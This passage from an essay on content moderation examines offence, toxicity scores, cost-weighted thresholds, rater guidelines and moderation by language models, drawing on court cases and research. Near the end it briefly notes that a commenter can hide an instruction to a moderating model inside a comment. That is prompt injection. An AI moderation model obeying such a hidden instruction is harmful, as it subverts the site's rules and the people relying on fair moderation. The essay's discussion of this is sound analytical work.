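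Mill's reply may suit a site that wants to stay neutral, because it lets the site discount offence taken at an opinion without deciding who is right. This would protect the atheist, but it would also discount the offence a Black reader takes at a calm argument that Black people are inferior. Many people would say that this argument wrongs the reader in a way that atheism doesn't wrong a believer. Saying so requires a view about which opinions deserve offence, and a site that acts on such a view is counting warranted offence.

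Someone then has to judge what is warranted. Part of that judgement is factual. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* describes a Burmese post that Facebook removed because it contained a word that can mean either China or the Chinese people. Facebook's Oversight Board concluded from the context that the author was attacking the Chinese state. If so, a reader who took offence on behalf of Chinese people had misunderstood the post, and a moderator can say that without having any opinion about China. But readers who understand comment A still disagree about whether it is an outrage or the truth.

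In *Offense to Others* (1985), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to set out when the law may restrict offensive conduct, without ruling on whose feelings are reasonable. The book concerns criminal law, so it sets a higher bar than a comment section needs. Feinberg held that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a ban, but that lawmakers must weigh it against the value of the conduct. Offence is more serious if it is intense, lasting, widespread and hard to avoid. It counts for less if people knowingly exposed themselves to it or are abnormally sensitive. In assessing the conduct, lawmakers should consider how much it matters to the person and to society, whether the person could do it somewhere else, whether the motive was spite, and what kind of place it happened in. Feinberg did not also require the offence to be reasonable, because officials would then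 be telling citizens what to feel.

A toxicity score reflects few of these factors other than how widespread the offence is. Comment B is about public policy, and when it appears under a news article, it annoys readers for a moment and they can scroll past it. Perspective would give the same words the same score if someone sent them every morning to one anti-abortion campaigner, even though they would then be hard to avoid and would look spiteful.

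The weighing doesn't fully escape the dilemma either. If "abnormal" means unusual, discounting abnormal sensitivity favours the majority. On a site with few Sikh readers, distress at a joke about turbans could look abnormal. Somebody also has to judge how much the joke is worth. But Feinberg firmly held that no amount of offence at a political opinion itself could justify banning it. He thought offence at the manner of expressing it sometimes could.

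### Hard cases

"Jesus was a prophet, not the son of God" is an article of faith for Muslims and blasphemy to many Christians. If felt offence counts, the verdict on the comment depends on how many of each read the site. If only warranted offence counts, a moderator has to decide whether sincerely denying a doctrine shows disrespect to the people who hold it. Some readers would reject the concept of blasphemy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "blasphemous" as a word that atheists are likely to find objectionable because of the values it carries. An atheist rater who thinks blasphemy is no offence at all would presumably tick "not toxic", and so would a Christian who thinks this comment falls just short of blasphemy, so the label doesn't show which view a rater holds.

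The comment "With great respect to the women here, I believe that nature has made them less fit to govern" contains no rude words. It would offend most readers of many sites, but hardly anyone on a forum whose members agree with it. A rule based on felt offence would therefore allow the comment where the belief is most common. A moderator who judges whether offence is warranted can remove it everywhere, by relying on the premise that women and men have equal standing. Few sites would be embarrassed to adopt that premise, but it is not value-neutral.

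A milder political claim can be harder to judge. "Abortion ends a human life" accuses nobody, yet it may offend many supporters of abortion rights and almost none of their opponents. "A woman's right to decide outweighs any claim of the fetus" may do the reverse. Under a rule based on felt offence, the readers' politics would determine which sentence is published. A moderator who judges whether offence is warranted could decide that neither sentence warrants it, because decent people disagree about abortion, and publish both. That treats the two sides alike, but the moderator then has to explain why the comment about women is different. The reason is probably that the moderator regards women's equality as settled and abortion as open. Judging warrant depends on a list of settled questions, and people who want to reopen one of them will think the list is biased.

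Reclaimed slurs can divide even the group they target, and a dispute over one of them reached the US Supreme Court.

### How American trademark law tested for offence

Simon Tam named his Asian-American rock band The Slants to take the sting out of a slur. The Patent and Trademark Office refused to register the name as a trademark because federal law barred marks that may "disparage" people, institutions or beliefs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matal v. Tam* (2017), an examiner first worked out what a mark meant and whom it referred to, then asked whether a "substantial composite" of that group, not necessarily a majority, would find it disparaging. In Tam's case the examiner cited dictionaries, a cancelled performance and complaints from bloggers and commenters. Under the office's guidelines, an applicant's good intentions or membership of the group did not change the finding.

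The trademark examiner did by hand what a toxicity classifier does by machine, and the reference group was the people the mark referred to. All eight participating justices found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and was therefore unconstitutional.

The government had argued that the law was neutral because it applied equally to every mark that demeaned anyone. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that it covered insults to Democrats and Republicans alike, but said it was still biased because "Giving offense is a viewpoint." It would even have barred registration of the slogan "Down with racists". Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a separate opinion that three others joined, wrote that an applicant could register a mark that praised a group but not one that criticised it. By the government's logic, he wrote, a law that let people praise public officials but not condemn them would be neutral.

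A rule can pass the swap test and still favour one kind of speaker. For example, a filter that penalises attacks on either party equally makes attacking harder than defending, which suits people who are content with how things are.

Two years later, in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a related bar on "immoral or scandalous" marks, after the office refused to register a clothing brand called FUCT. This time the office had asked what a substantial part of the *general public* would find shocking or offensive. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the law separated ideas that fit conventional morality from ideas that defy it. The office had registered "Say No to Drugs" but refused "Marijuana Cola". It had registered "Jesus Died for You" for clothing but refused "Madonna" for wine, on the ground that it would shock people's sense of propriety. Kagan called the refusals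 understandable, since many Americans would find the rejected marks offensive, but the Court struck the bar down. She chose her examples to make a point, but they closely match the worry that relying on felt offence makes a majority's creed the standard.

These rulings don't bind a private site. The First Amendment restrains government, so a newspaper may delete comment A, comment B or both. Bortone and Pasta (2026) note in *From Hate Speech to Toxicity* that the Court recognised broad editorial discretion in content moderation in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Few sites would want to adopt the rule anyway, because a site that treated giving offence as a protected viewpoint could not remove an insult for being offensive. The fear that officials will silence their critics also applies less to a gardening forum than to a government, though a platform with billions of users may be closer to the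 government. Kennedy's reasoning still matters to a private site that calls its filter neutral, because applying a rule to all parties doesn't make it neutral between praise and criticism.

### Judging only the manner

The government's lawyers in *Brunetti* proposed that the trademark office should refuse only marks that shock people by their *mode* of expression, whatever view they express. The majority replied that the law didn't say that, and declined to say whether a new law limited to lewd, sexually explicit or profane marks would be constitutional. Four of the nine justices were more open to such a law. Alito wrote that Congress could still bar vulgar terms that "play no real part in the expression of ideas". Justice Stephen Breyer thought that highly vulgar words, standing by themselves, don't typically convey any particular viewpoint.

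A comment section could do the same by acting against insults, threats and profanity and ignoring opinions. This is probably the best answer to the dilemma. Commenters can comply without giving up anything they believe, and moderators don't have to know who is right about God or abortion. Readers with different politics are also more likely to agree on whether "Shut up, you moron" is an insult than on whether "Abortion ends a human life" is an affront.

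A rule about manner would separate kinds of speech that a toxicity score combines. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* distinguishes incivility, intolerance and violent threats. Political Science Now's *Americans Show Little Support for Content Moderation of Toxic Speech* describes incivility as rude or inconsiderate language and intolerance as speech that aims to undermine or harm groups of people. The rule would cover incivility but not intolerance. Threats don't quite fit under manner, since they can be made politely, but a site can ban them without judging anyone's politics.

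Comments A and B are a harder test. Neither contains profanity or a threat, but "blood on their hands" could count as an insult to everyone who votes the other way. If the site returned both comments, A's author might write, "I believe that abortion is the unjust killing of a child, and that people who vote for it share the responsibility." B's author might write, "I believe that abortion bans force women to give up their bodies, and that people who vote for them share the responsibility." The site would have treated both authors alike, and both revisions would keep most of the original opinion.

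But both authors could object that they meant "murder" and "slavery" literally, so a site that removes the words has edited their opinions. Even profanity can carry part of a message. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who wore a jacket reading "Fuck the Draft" in a courthouse, partly because people often choose words for their emotional force as much as for their literal meaning. "I oppose conscription" would have expressed his position but not his anger. Judging manner alone therefore works well for personal abuse and less well when the opinion is itself an accusation.

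### The burden on protest

Another objection is that politeness rules are easier to follow for people who have little to be angry about. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, draw on a tradition of thinkers, including the sociologist Norbert Elias and several feminist scholars, who see civility as a standard that elites set and use to shut others out. On this view, angry speech can help people who lack an equal voice gain one, and a filter that removes it protects existing inequalities.

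Oh and Downey tested Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets about abortion in Ireland in 2018 and more than six million in the United States in 2020. In both countries, Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. It also missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets written with humour or in a quasi-intellectual tone. The exact size of the gaps is uncertain because Oh and Downey used software to guess each author's gender and word lists to identify incivility and intolerance. Those lists could also miss politely worded contempt.

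Like the Twitter suspensions during the 2020 election, these higher scores don't by themselves prove bias. Oh and Downey's complaint is about unequal effects, and it depends on who counts as the protester. In Ireland in 2018, supporters of abortion rights were campaigning to change the constitution. In the United States in 2020, *Roe v. Wade* was still in force, so supporters there were defending an existing constitutional right and their opponents were trying to overturn it. Oh and Downey could answer that women faced inequality in both countries, and an American abortion opponent could answer that the unborn had no voice.

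Oh and Downey propose that moderators stop policing incivility and concentrate on intolerance and hate speech, with attention to who is speaking. In a later paper, Oh puts equal participation ahead of civility as the aim of moderation. This approach would catch the courteous comment about women and spare a reclaimed slur. But Oh and Downey define intolerance as a failure to see others as political equals, and the writers of A and B might each accuse the other of exactly that. Moderators would again have to decide which accusation is warranted.

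Mill observed that people usually want to forbid sarcasm and invective only when they are aimed at the prevailing opinion. He argued that dissenters must use carefully moderate language to be heard, while abuse from the majority deters people from disagreeing. If he had to choose, he wrote, he would rather discourage offensive attacks on unbelief than on religion. But he thought the law should restrain neither, and left it to public opinion to condemn unfair argument on either side. A website doesn't make law, so it can restrain both. Mill's remarks suggest that it should at least check whether its moderators do, because a neutral rule can be enforced one-sidedly if most reports come from the majority's supporters.

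### What toxicity leaves out

Bortone and Pasta worry more broadly about measuring toxicity instead of hate speech. The concept of hate speech grew out of post-war efforts against racist propaganda and later campaigns for civil rights. It concerns what they call discriminatory harm, the exclusion or subordination of a group. Toxicity came from psychology and computing and concerns conversational harm, such as hostility that drives people out of a discussion. Toxicity is easier to score, but Bortone and Pasta argue that it can "depoliticise" online harm by turning a question about power and equality into one about the quality of a conversation.

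Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they don't say that either category should take priority. They ask people who measure toxicity to explain why they chose it and how far it shifts attention away from discrimination. This resembles Alexandrova's demand that researchers state their value judgements. The case for it is strong, because scoring only toxicity treats a hostile tone as more important than courteous contempt, even if nobody at the site consciously decided that it was.

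If someone posts the courteous comment about women being less fit to govern, and a woman replies, "You sexist idiot," a filter that judges only manner will publish the comment and remove her reply. It applies the same rule to both, since it would also have removed the first comment if that had called someone an idiot, but many people would think it removed the wrong one.

A rule about hate speech would catch the original comment, but it would require a list of protected groups and a view about what demeans them. A site can use this rule alongside the rule about manner if it keeps them separate instead of merging them into one toxicity score. It could apply the rule about manner to everyone and openly defend the hate speech rule as a moral commitment. An author whose comment was removed could then find out whether the site objected to the wording or the opinion.

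## From a score to a decision: thresholds and the cost of errors

A site that has settled its rules still has to apply them to comments it is unsure about. Suppose a classifier estimates a 60% probability that comment A breaks a rule against insults. If the site removes A, it has a 40% chance of silencing someone who broke no rule, and if it publishes A, it has a 60% chance of letting an insult through. The 60% estimate doesn't settle which risk the site should take.

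### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting a claim on incomplete evidence when some errors are morally worse than others. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". An inspector should require much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

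Defenders of value-free science can accept, as Weber did, that values guide the choice of problems, because that choice comes before the science begins. Rudner's argument is harder for them to answer, because even an unbiased scientist has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face such decisions long before they accept a theory. Her main example is a study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The last time, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, which may lead to weak regulation and more illness, while calling every doubtful growth a cancer may burden industry needlessly.

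People who rate comments face much the same choice. When in doubt, they can protect authors by ticking "not toxic" or readers by ticking "toxic". A developer can't tell which kind of caution went into a label that combines their answers.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a comment breaks the rule. Let C1 be the cost of a false positive, which here means flagging an acceptable comment, and C2 the cost of a false negative, which means missing a violation. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging the comment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C2. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the standard principle for such cases, which is to choose the option with the lower expected cost. The site should therefore flag the comment when

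(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The right-hand side is the threshold. For a comment with p = 0.6, three views of the costs give these results:

| Cost of a false positive to a false negative | Threshold | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of leaving it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Flag |
| 4:1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Leave |
| 1:4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Flag |

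Someone who cares most about free expression might choose 4:1 because they think wrongly silencing one person is as bad as letting four insults through. Someone who has watched abuse drive friends off a site might choose 1:4. They can agree on the probability that comment A breaks the rule and still disagree about whether to remove it. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally as a cost ratio, that gives a threshold of about 0.91.

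The formula also works backwards. A site with threshold t acts as if C1/C2 were t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful flag is nine times as bad as a miss. The site's managers may never have made that comparison, and may have chosen 0.9 only because they have few moderators. But their choice still involves a judgement, since they have decided that they would rather accept the extra misses than pay for another moderator.

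A single threshold is also hard to defend because some violations are much worse than others. If missing a death threat is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding back a harmless comment, the site should hold back any comment with more than a 5% chance of being a threat. Using the same threshold for mild rudeness would hold back far too many harmless comments.

### What p stands for

The formula requires the probability that a comment breaks a rule. A toxicity score estimates the share of people who would call the comment toxic, so using the score as that probability is a further choice.

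Suppose the rule is "Remove whatever offends most readers", and a reliable survey finds that a comment offends 60% of them. Then the comment breaks the rule, and p is close to 1. If the 60% is only an estimate with a typical error of 10 percentage points, the chance that the comment offends more than half of readers is about 84%. At a cost ratio of 4:1, the site should remove the comment, because p is 0.84 and the threshold is 0.8. A site that used the 60% share as p would publish it.

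If the rule forbids only comments that warrant offence, the share of people who are offended is at best evidence that a comment breaks the rule, just as the share of pathologists who see a cancer is evidence that the patient has one. If six raters in ten are offended, all six may have misread the comment. If the rule forbids threats, the share of people who are offended may be of very little use to the site.

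A site could defend using the share directly by giving C1 and C2 new meanings. C2 would be the cost of showing the comment to a reader it offends, and C1 the cost of hiding it from a reader who would have been glad to see it. The threshold formula stays the same, but the site is now using it to weigh some people's interests against other people's rather than to weigh two possible mistakes. A better classifier would not help the 40% who lose a comment they wanted to read, because their loss does not come from a classification error. This version also leaves out the author's interests, unless the site adds a separate cost for silencing someone.

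### Jeffrey's reply

A supplier of scores can say that weighing errors is the customer's job, because the supplier only reports a number and the customer picks the threshold. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this defence for scientists in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He considered the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, when a doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who simply accepted or rejected the claim would serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh the consequences of being wrong.

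Perspective followed this division of labour closely by leaving thresholds to its customers. If comment A has a probability of 0.6, a site for teenagers with a ratio of 1:4 can hold it back, while a political forum with a ratio of 4:1 can publish it. A supplier that imposed one threshold on both would make the mistake Jeffrey warned against.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 0.6 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he listed Rudner's point among the "great difficulties" with his own view and allowed that they might be fatal to it. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that philosophers usually overlook this concession. They cite Jeffrey as if he had shown that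 scientists can just report how confident they are, when his firm conclusion was only that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses.

A classifier makes Rudner's point easier to assess, because it outputs 0.6 whether or not anyone accepts that score. But its supplier does accept that the scores are accurate enough to release. Scores that are typically off by 0.15 may be harmless on a site where a person reads every flagged comment, but harmful on one that deletes comments automatically. Following Jeffrey, the supplier can publish the size of the errors and let customers decide whether they are acceptable.

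That answer works only for errors that customers can see. Douglas objects to Jeffrey's division of labour partly because scientists take risks in their methods and data that the people who use the results never learn about. A newspaper can choose its own threshold, but it can't allow for the way raters handled doubtful comments if it doesn't know who the raters were or what instructions they were given. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that scientists who advise policy makers can't, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements. A supplier that recommends a threshold to a customer is in a similar position.

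### Whether training brings the judgement back

Jeffrey's defence also assumes that a developer can build a classifier without deciding how bad each error is. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that this is often impossible, because somebody has to set the training penalty for each kind of error. Karaca's main example is a bank that wants a classifier to approve or refuse loans. If the bank prioritizes security, it should set a higher penalty for approving a bad customer than for refusing a good one. If it wants to take risks, it should do the reverse, and the same data will then produce a different classifier.

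Setting both penalties to the same value is still a choice. Training then maximizes accuracy, the share of correct decisions, which can be a poor goal. If 5 comments in 100 break the rules, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

Karaca's bank program only says yes or no, however. The cross-entropy penalty behind Perspective pulls each score towards the share of raters who said "toxic", and nobody has to decide which error is worse to calculate it. A developer could build in a decision by weighting the two halves of the penalty:

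−[C2 · y · log s + C1 · (1 − y) · log(1 − s)],

where y is the label and s is the score. The penalty is then lowest at

s = C2 · y / (C2 · y + C1 · (1 − y)).

For a label of 0.6, the best score is 0.6 when the costs are equal, 0.27 when their ratio is 4:1, and 0.86 when it is 1:4. With unequal costs, the score would combine the share of raters who object with somebody's view of free expression, so it would no longer estimate that share.

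A developer can make a program treat the errors as unequal without intending to. Elkan proved that changing the proportion of negative examples in the training data can have this effect. Developers often add extra toxic comments because ordinary collections contain so few. Doubling their number has the same effect as doubling C2, and would raise a score of 0.6 to 0.75. A customer can undo this effect, but only if the supplier discloses the proportions.

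Even an unweighted score serves some customers better than others. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, given enough data, applying a threshold after training is the best method if the program can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best program depends on the cost ratio. A site with a threshold of 0.8 needs scores to be accurate around 0.8. Whether a mild remark gets 0.1 or 0.2 hardly matters to that site, but it matters a great deal to one with a threshold of 0.2. No classifier captures human language perfectly, so a supplier that gives every customer the same program will favour some thresholds, though perhaps only slightly.

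Choosing between finished programs raises the same problem. Suppose a site gets 1,000 comments, of which 50 break its rules. One program catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable comments, so it makes 5 misses and 95 wrongful flags. Another catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%, so it makes 15 misses and 19 wrongful flags. The second is better unless a miss is more than 7.6 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Karaca agrees with Jeffrey that counting these errors is free of social values once someone has chosen the test data, but deciding which program is good enough depends on social values.

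Some philosophers go further and argue that every learning program must contain values, because data never single out one conclusion and something else has to fill the gap. Sterkenburg thinks this does not follow, since factual beliefs can fill much of the gap. A developer who designs a classifier to treat "idi0t" like "idiot" is relying on a belief about how people spell insults, and does so because it makes the predictions more accurate. Sterkenburg still expects other considerations to play a part in practice. For example, developers often choose a penalty partly because it is easy to compute. He also regards the decision that a trained program performs well enough as a natural place for inductive risk.

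So a supplier can keep its own view of how serious each error is largely out of a score, provided that it trains the model to output probabilities and publishes what went into them. It can't do so if it returns a verdict, such as Llama Guard's "safe" or "unsafe", because any such label depends on a judgment about how serious the two errors are. A default threshold has much the same effect on customers who never change it. The usual default of 0.5 treats wrongly silencing an author and leaving a reader exposed to an insult as equally serious.

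### Describing a comment and judging a violation

Raters may also weigh the costs of error themselves, depending on the wording of the question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of collecting labels, using four invented policies: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for a block of flats and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each policy banned anything with at least one of three features. The comment guidelines, for example, banned threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion.

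Each of the four settings had 2,000 items. The first three used photographs, and the fourth used texts from Civil Comments. In one condition, participants did not see the rule. They said whether each of three features was present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if any was. In the other, participants saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

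People were more likely to say that an item had a feature than that it broke the rule against that feature. The two methods ought to give the same result, since a comment that contains a threat breaks a rule against threats. For meals and pets, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the methods by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points.

The gap was less than 8 points for both comments and clothing. The two methods gave significantly different results for only 3.5% of individual comments, compared with 37.8% of meals, although 20 answers per condition are too few to detect a small difference on any one item. The researchers had picked comments in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so the average gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary page, where most comments are harmless.

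The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The gap remained even when they told the first group what the features were for, such as checking whether comments were "respectful". It also made no difference whether the second group gave a verdict before or after picking out features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people weigh errors differently in the two tasks because a wrong verdict may harm somebody, while a wrong description is merely inaccurate. Under the threshold formula, this difference could change a rater's answer. Suppose a rater is 60% sure that a comment is a threat. When asked whether it is a threat, the rater treats both errors as equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5 and the answer is yes. When asked whether it breaks the rule, the same rater might consider a false accusation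 twice as bad as a miss, which would raise the threshold to 0.67 and change the answer to no.

A program trained on descriptions learns from labels that contain more violations, so it finds more violations in new items. In all four settings, such programs had higher false positive rates than programs trained on direct verdicts, measured against people's direct verdicts on the rule. For comments, training a small language model on verdicts instead of descriptions raised its accuracy by about 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on descriptions raised accuracy by only 2.1%. These figures are rough because results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

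Calling the extra flags mistakes assumes that the direct verdicts are right. A strict moderator might reply that people see the threats and lack the nerve to act on them. But a site that says it enforces its users' standards can't easily argue this, because people gave the lenient verdicts when they saw the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues mention Perspective as an example of a system that used factual labels to judge violations. That description fits imperfectly, because "toxic" is partly an evaluation, but Jigsaw's raters were not applying the rules of the sites that later used their answers. A site that deletes high-scoring comments may therefore be stricter than people applying its own rules would be, even with a carefully chosen threshold. The simplest remedy they propose is to test the program on labels from the setting where it will be used. A newspaper could show a few hundred of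 its own comments to people who have read its rules and compare their verdicts with the program's.

### Removal, lower ranking and warnings

The cost of a wrongful flag depends on what the site does with flagged comments. Removal silences the author. Lower ranking leaves the comment up but costs it readers. A warning before posting takes a few seconds of the author's time. The milder actions also prevent less harm when a comment really does break the rules, so the formula needs a small change. If D is the damage an action does to an acceptable comment and B is the harm it prevents when the comment is a violation, the action is worth taking when

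p > D / (D + B).

Suppose a published violation does 10 units of harm. With invented figures for each action, a comment with p = 0.6 gives these results:

| Action | Damage if the comment is acceptable (D) | Harm prevented if it is a violation (B) | Threshold | Expected benefit at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | −10 |
| Rank lower | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Warn before posting | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

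On these figures, the site should rank the comment lower. At p = 0.3 only a warning is worthwhile, and at p = 0.9 removal is best. People who disagree about whether to remove a doubtful comment may therefore agree on something milder.

These figures may understate the harm of ranking comments lower. Authors usually notice when a comment disappears and can complain, but they may never know that one has moved to the bottom of the page, so the site won't hear about its mistakes. Warnings are better in this respect, since an author who thinks the software is wrong can ignore them and post anyway.

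Twitter tested such warnings in a randomised experiment, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) describe in *Reconsidering Tweets*. Users who were about to post something that the company's software classified as offensive saw a prompt to reconsider. They posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group that got no prompt. Part of the fall came from tweets they revised or abandoned, but they also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and the tweets that had triggered a prompt drew fewer offensive replies.

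A fall of 6% is useful for such a small intervention, but it leaves most offensive tweets in place. Someone who means to threaten another user can dismiss the prompt, so a site still needs to remove threats. The 6% figure also doesn't measure how many people withdrew an acceptable tweet, which is the main harm of a mistaken warning. One needless prompt is a minor nuisance, but a person whose ordinary dialect triggers the software every day may reasonably conclude that they aren't welcome on the site. D for that person is much higher than 0.25.

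## Standards set by companies, governments and human rights law

A newspaper may prefer not to choose raters, define offence or weigh one kind of mistake against another itself. It could instead adopt a rule from a recognised authority and use software only to apply it, as a referee enforces the league's rules. The software would then need no built-in position on abortion or rudeness. The authority might be the company that owns the site, a government or international human rights law.

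### Company policies

A company's authority over its site rests on ownership and on the terms users accept when they sign up. Few people read those terms, so their consent is weak, but a newspaper needs no stronger basis for choosing which letters to print.

A company writes a policy that defines what it prohibits, with exceptions and examples. Its moderators have to follow the policy even when they disagree with it. Some policies are very long. In 2021 a whistleblower leaked 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators.

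In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much such guidelines lead people to set aside their own views. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Use your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
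| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 73.9%, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The short definition didn't help. Raters who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as raters who gave their personal opinions, so they probably relied on their own opinions too. Only the detailed guidelines led raters to apply a shared standard.

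High agreement means that raters apply the same rule, but the rule can be very partial. Suppose the newspaper's guidelines prohibit calling abortion murder and permit calling abortion bans slavery. Twenty raters could apply them with a kappa of 1, always flagging comment A and never flagging comment B. They could apply the opposite guidelines just as consistently. The two sets of guidelines can't both be neutral, but either could produce the same kappa as a rule that covers both comments.

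Guidelines raise agreement among raters by settling questions on which they would otherwise differ. Some of these questions are trivial, such as whether a misspelt slur counts as a slur. Others are part of the political dispute, such as whether "murder" in comment A is an insult to voters or a sincere moral claim. Readers still disagree about that question after the guidelines have settled it for raters.

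Röttger and colleagues describe guidelines as encoding "one specific belief", not as neutral, and warn that the choice of belief may ignore minorities who had no part in it. They value guidelines partly because outsiders can read the belief and challenge it. Guidelines also make disagreement between raters more informative, since it means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. When raters give their own views, a researcher can't easily tell a mistake from a sincere difference of opinion. Jigsaw's form, which gave raters only a short definition and little else, seems to fall between the two methods. Röttger and colleagues consider that the worst position, because the labels neither show the range of people's beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

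A company with a detailed policy can secure same treatment by the standard of its own rule, so Comment A gets the same verdict whichever moderator is on duty. Users may object that nobody elected the company, and that its owners may write rules to please advertisers or politicians. The company can reply that people who dislike its rules can post elsewhere, which is a good reply for a local newspaper but a weaker one for a platform that most of the commenter's friends use.

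### Precise rules and open standards

Even the style of a policy affects who benefits from it. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) applies a distinction from legal theory between rules and standards. A rule is specific, like a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, while a standard is open-ended, like a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Whoever writes a rule makes the important choices in advance, but a standard leaves them to whoever enforces it. The paper treats the choice between rules and standards as political, and quotes the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy, who held that nobody can make it neutrally.

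A site could set a rule, such as a ban on "calling voters murderers or slaveholders", or a standard, such as "treat other readers with respect". A's author could comply with the rule by writing that voters "helped to kill children", which is almost as harsh. A moderator could reject that wording under the standard, but one who sympathises with A's author could excuse it.

Facebook had no clear policy when it began in 2004. Its hate speech policy gradually moved from standards towards rules, at least until 2025. Keydar and colleagues argue that enforcement by language models moves back towards standards. A model considers context in ways that nobody wrote down, as if it were applying a huge number of tiny rules, which they call "rules by the millions". Users can read the precise written rule, but can't find out which of the tiny rules decided their case.

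### Models that read the policy

A company can also give its policy to a language model instead of human moderators, and change the policy by editing its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models made for this, which return their reasoning along with the verdict. OpenAI leaves the choice of policy entirely to the developer.

*CoPE* (2025) introduces a smaller model of the same kind and says developers can use it to enforce diverse standards "without relying on predefined value judgments". This is close to a claim of value-freedom, and it is partly fair because the policy contains most of the value judgements. However, the model still has to interpret words like "demeaning", and it learned to do so from human judgements. OpenAI, for example, developed its approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.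 If the experts read "demeaning" narrowly, a model trained this way probably will too.

These models also make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about every policy. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model that OpenAI adapted to make it. This measure is harsh, since a model that is right about each of five policies 86% of the time would be right about all five only 47% of the time if its mistakes were independent. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better. It warns that the model's reasoning may misdescribe the policy, so a site that sent this reasoning to A's author might be giving a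 false explanation.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, the models reached an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. At their best, models that reasoned from written rules did about as well as models that generalised from past decisions. An authority can therefore express its standard as a set of precedents instead of written rules, much as judges do in common-law countries.

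Instructions other than the site's policy may also affect the verdict. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models give their developer's instructions priority over those of a site that uses the model. A site that wants to allow reclaimed slurs may therefore get verdicts that reflect the developer's caution. A commenter can also hide an instruction to the model inside a comment. When Civelli and colleagues gave a small Llama model left-wing characters in the prompt, it labelled more content as hate speech than it did with right-wing ones, whichever side the content attacked.

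Neumann and colleagues also worry about sites where volunteers write and enforce the rules. Volunteers learn what a rule means by arguing about difficult cases, and they may lose that knowledge if a model decides the cases for them. They may also start wording their rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

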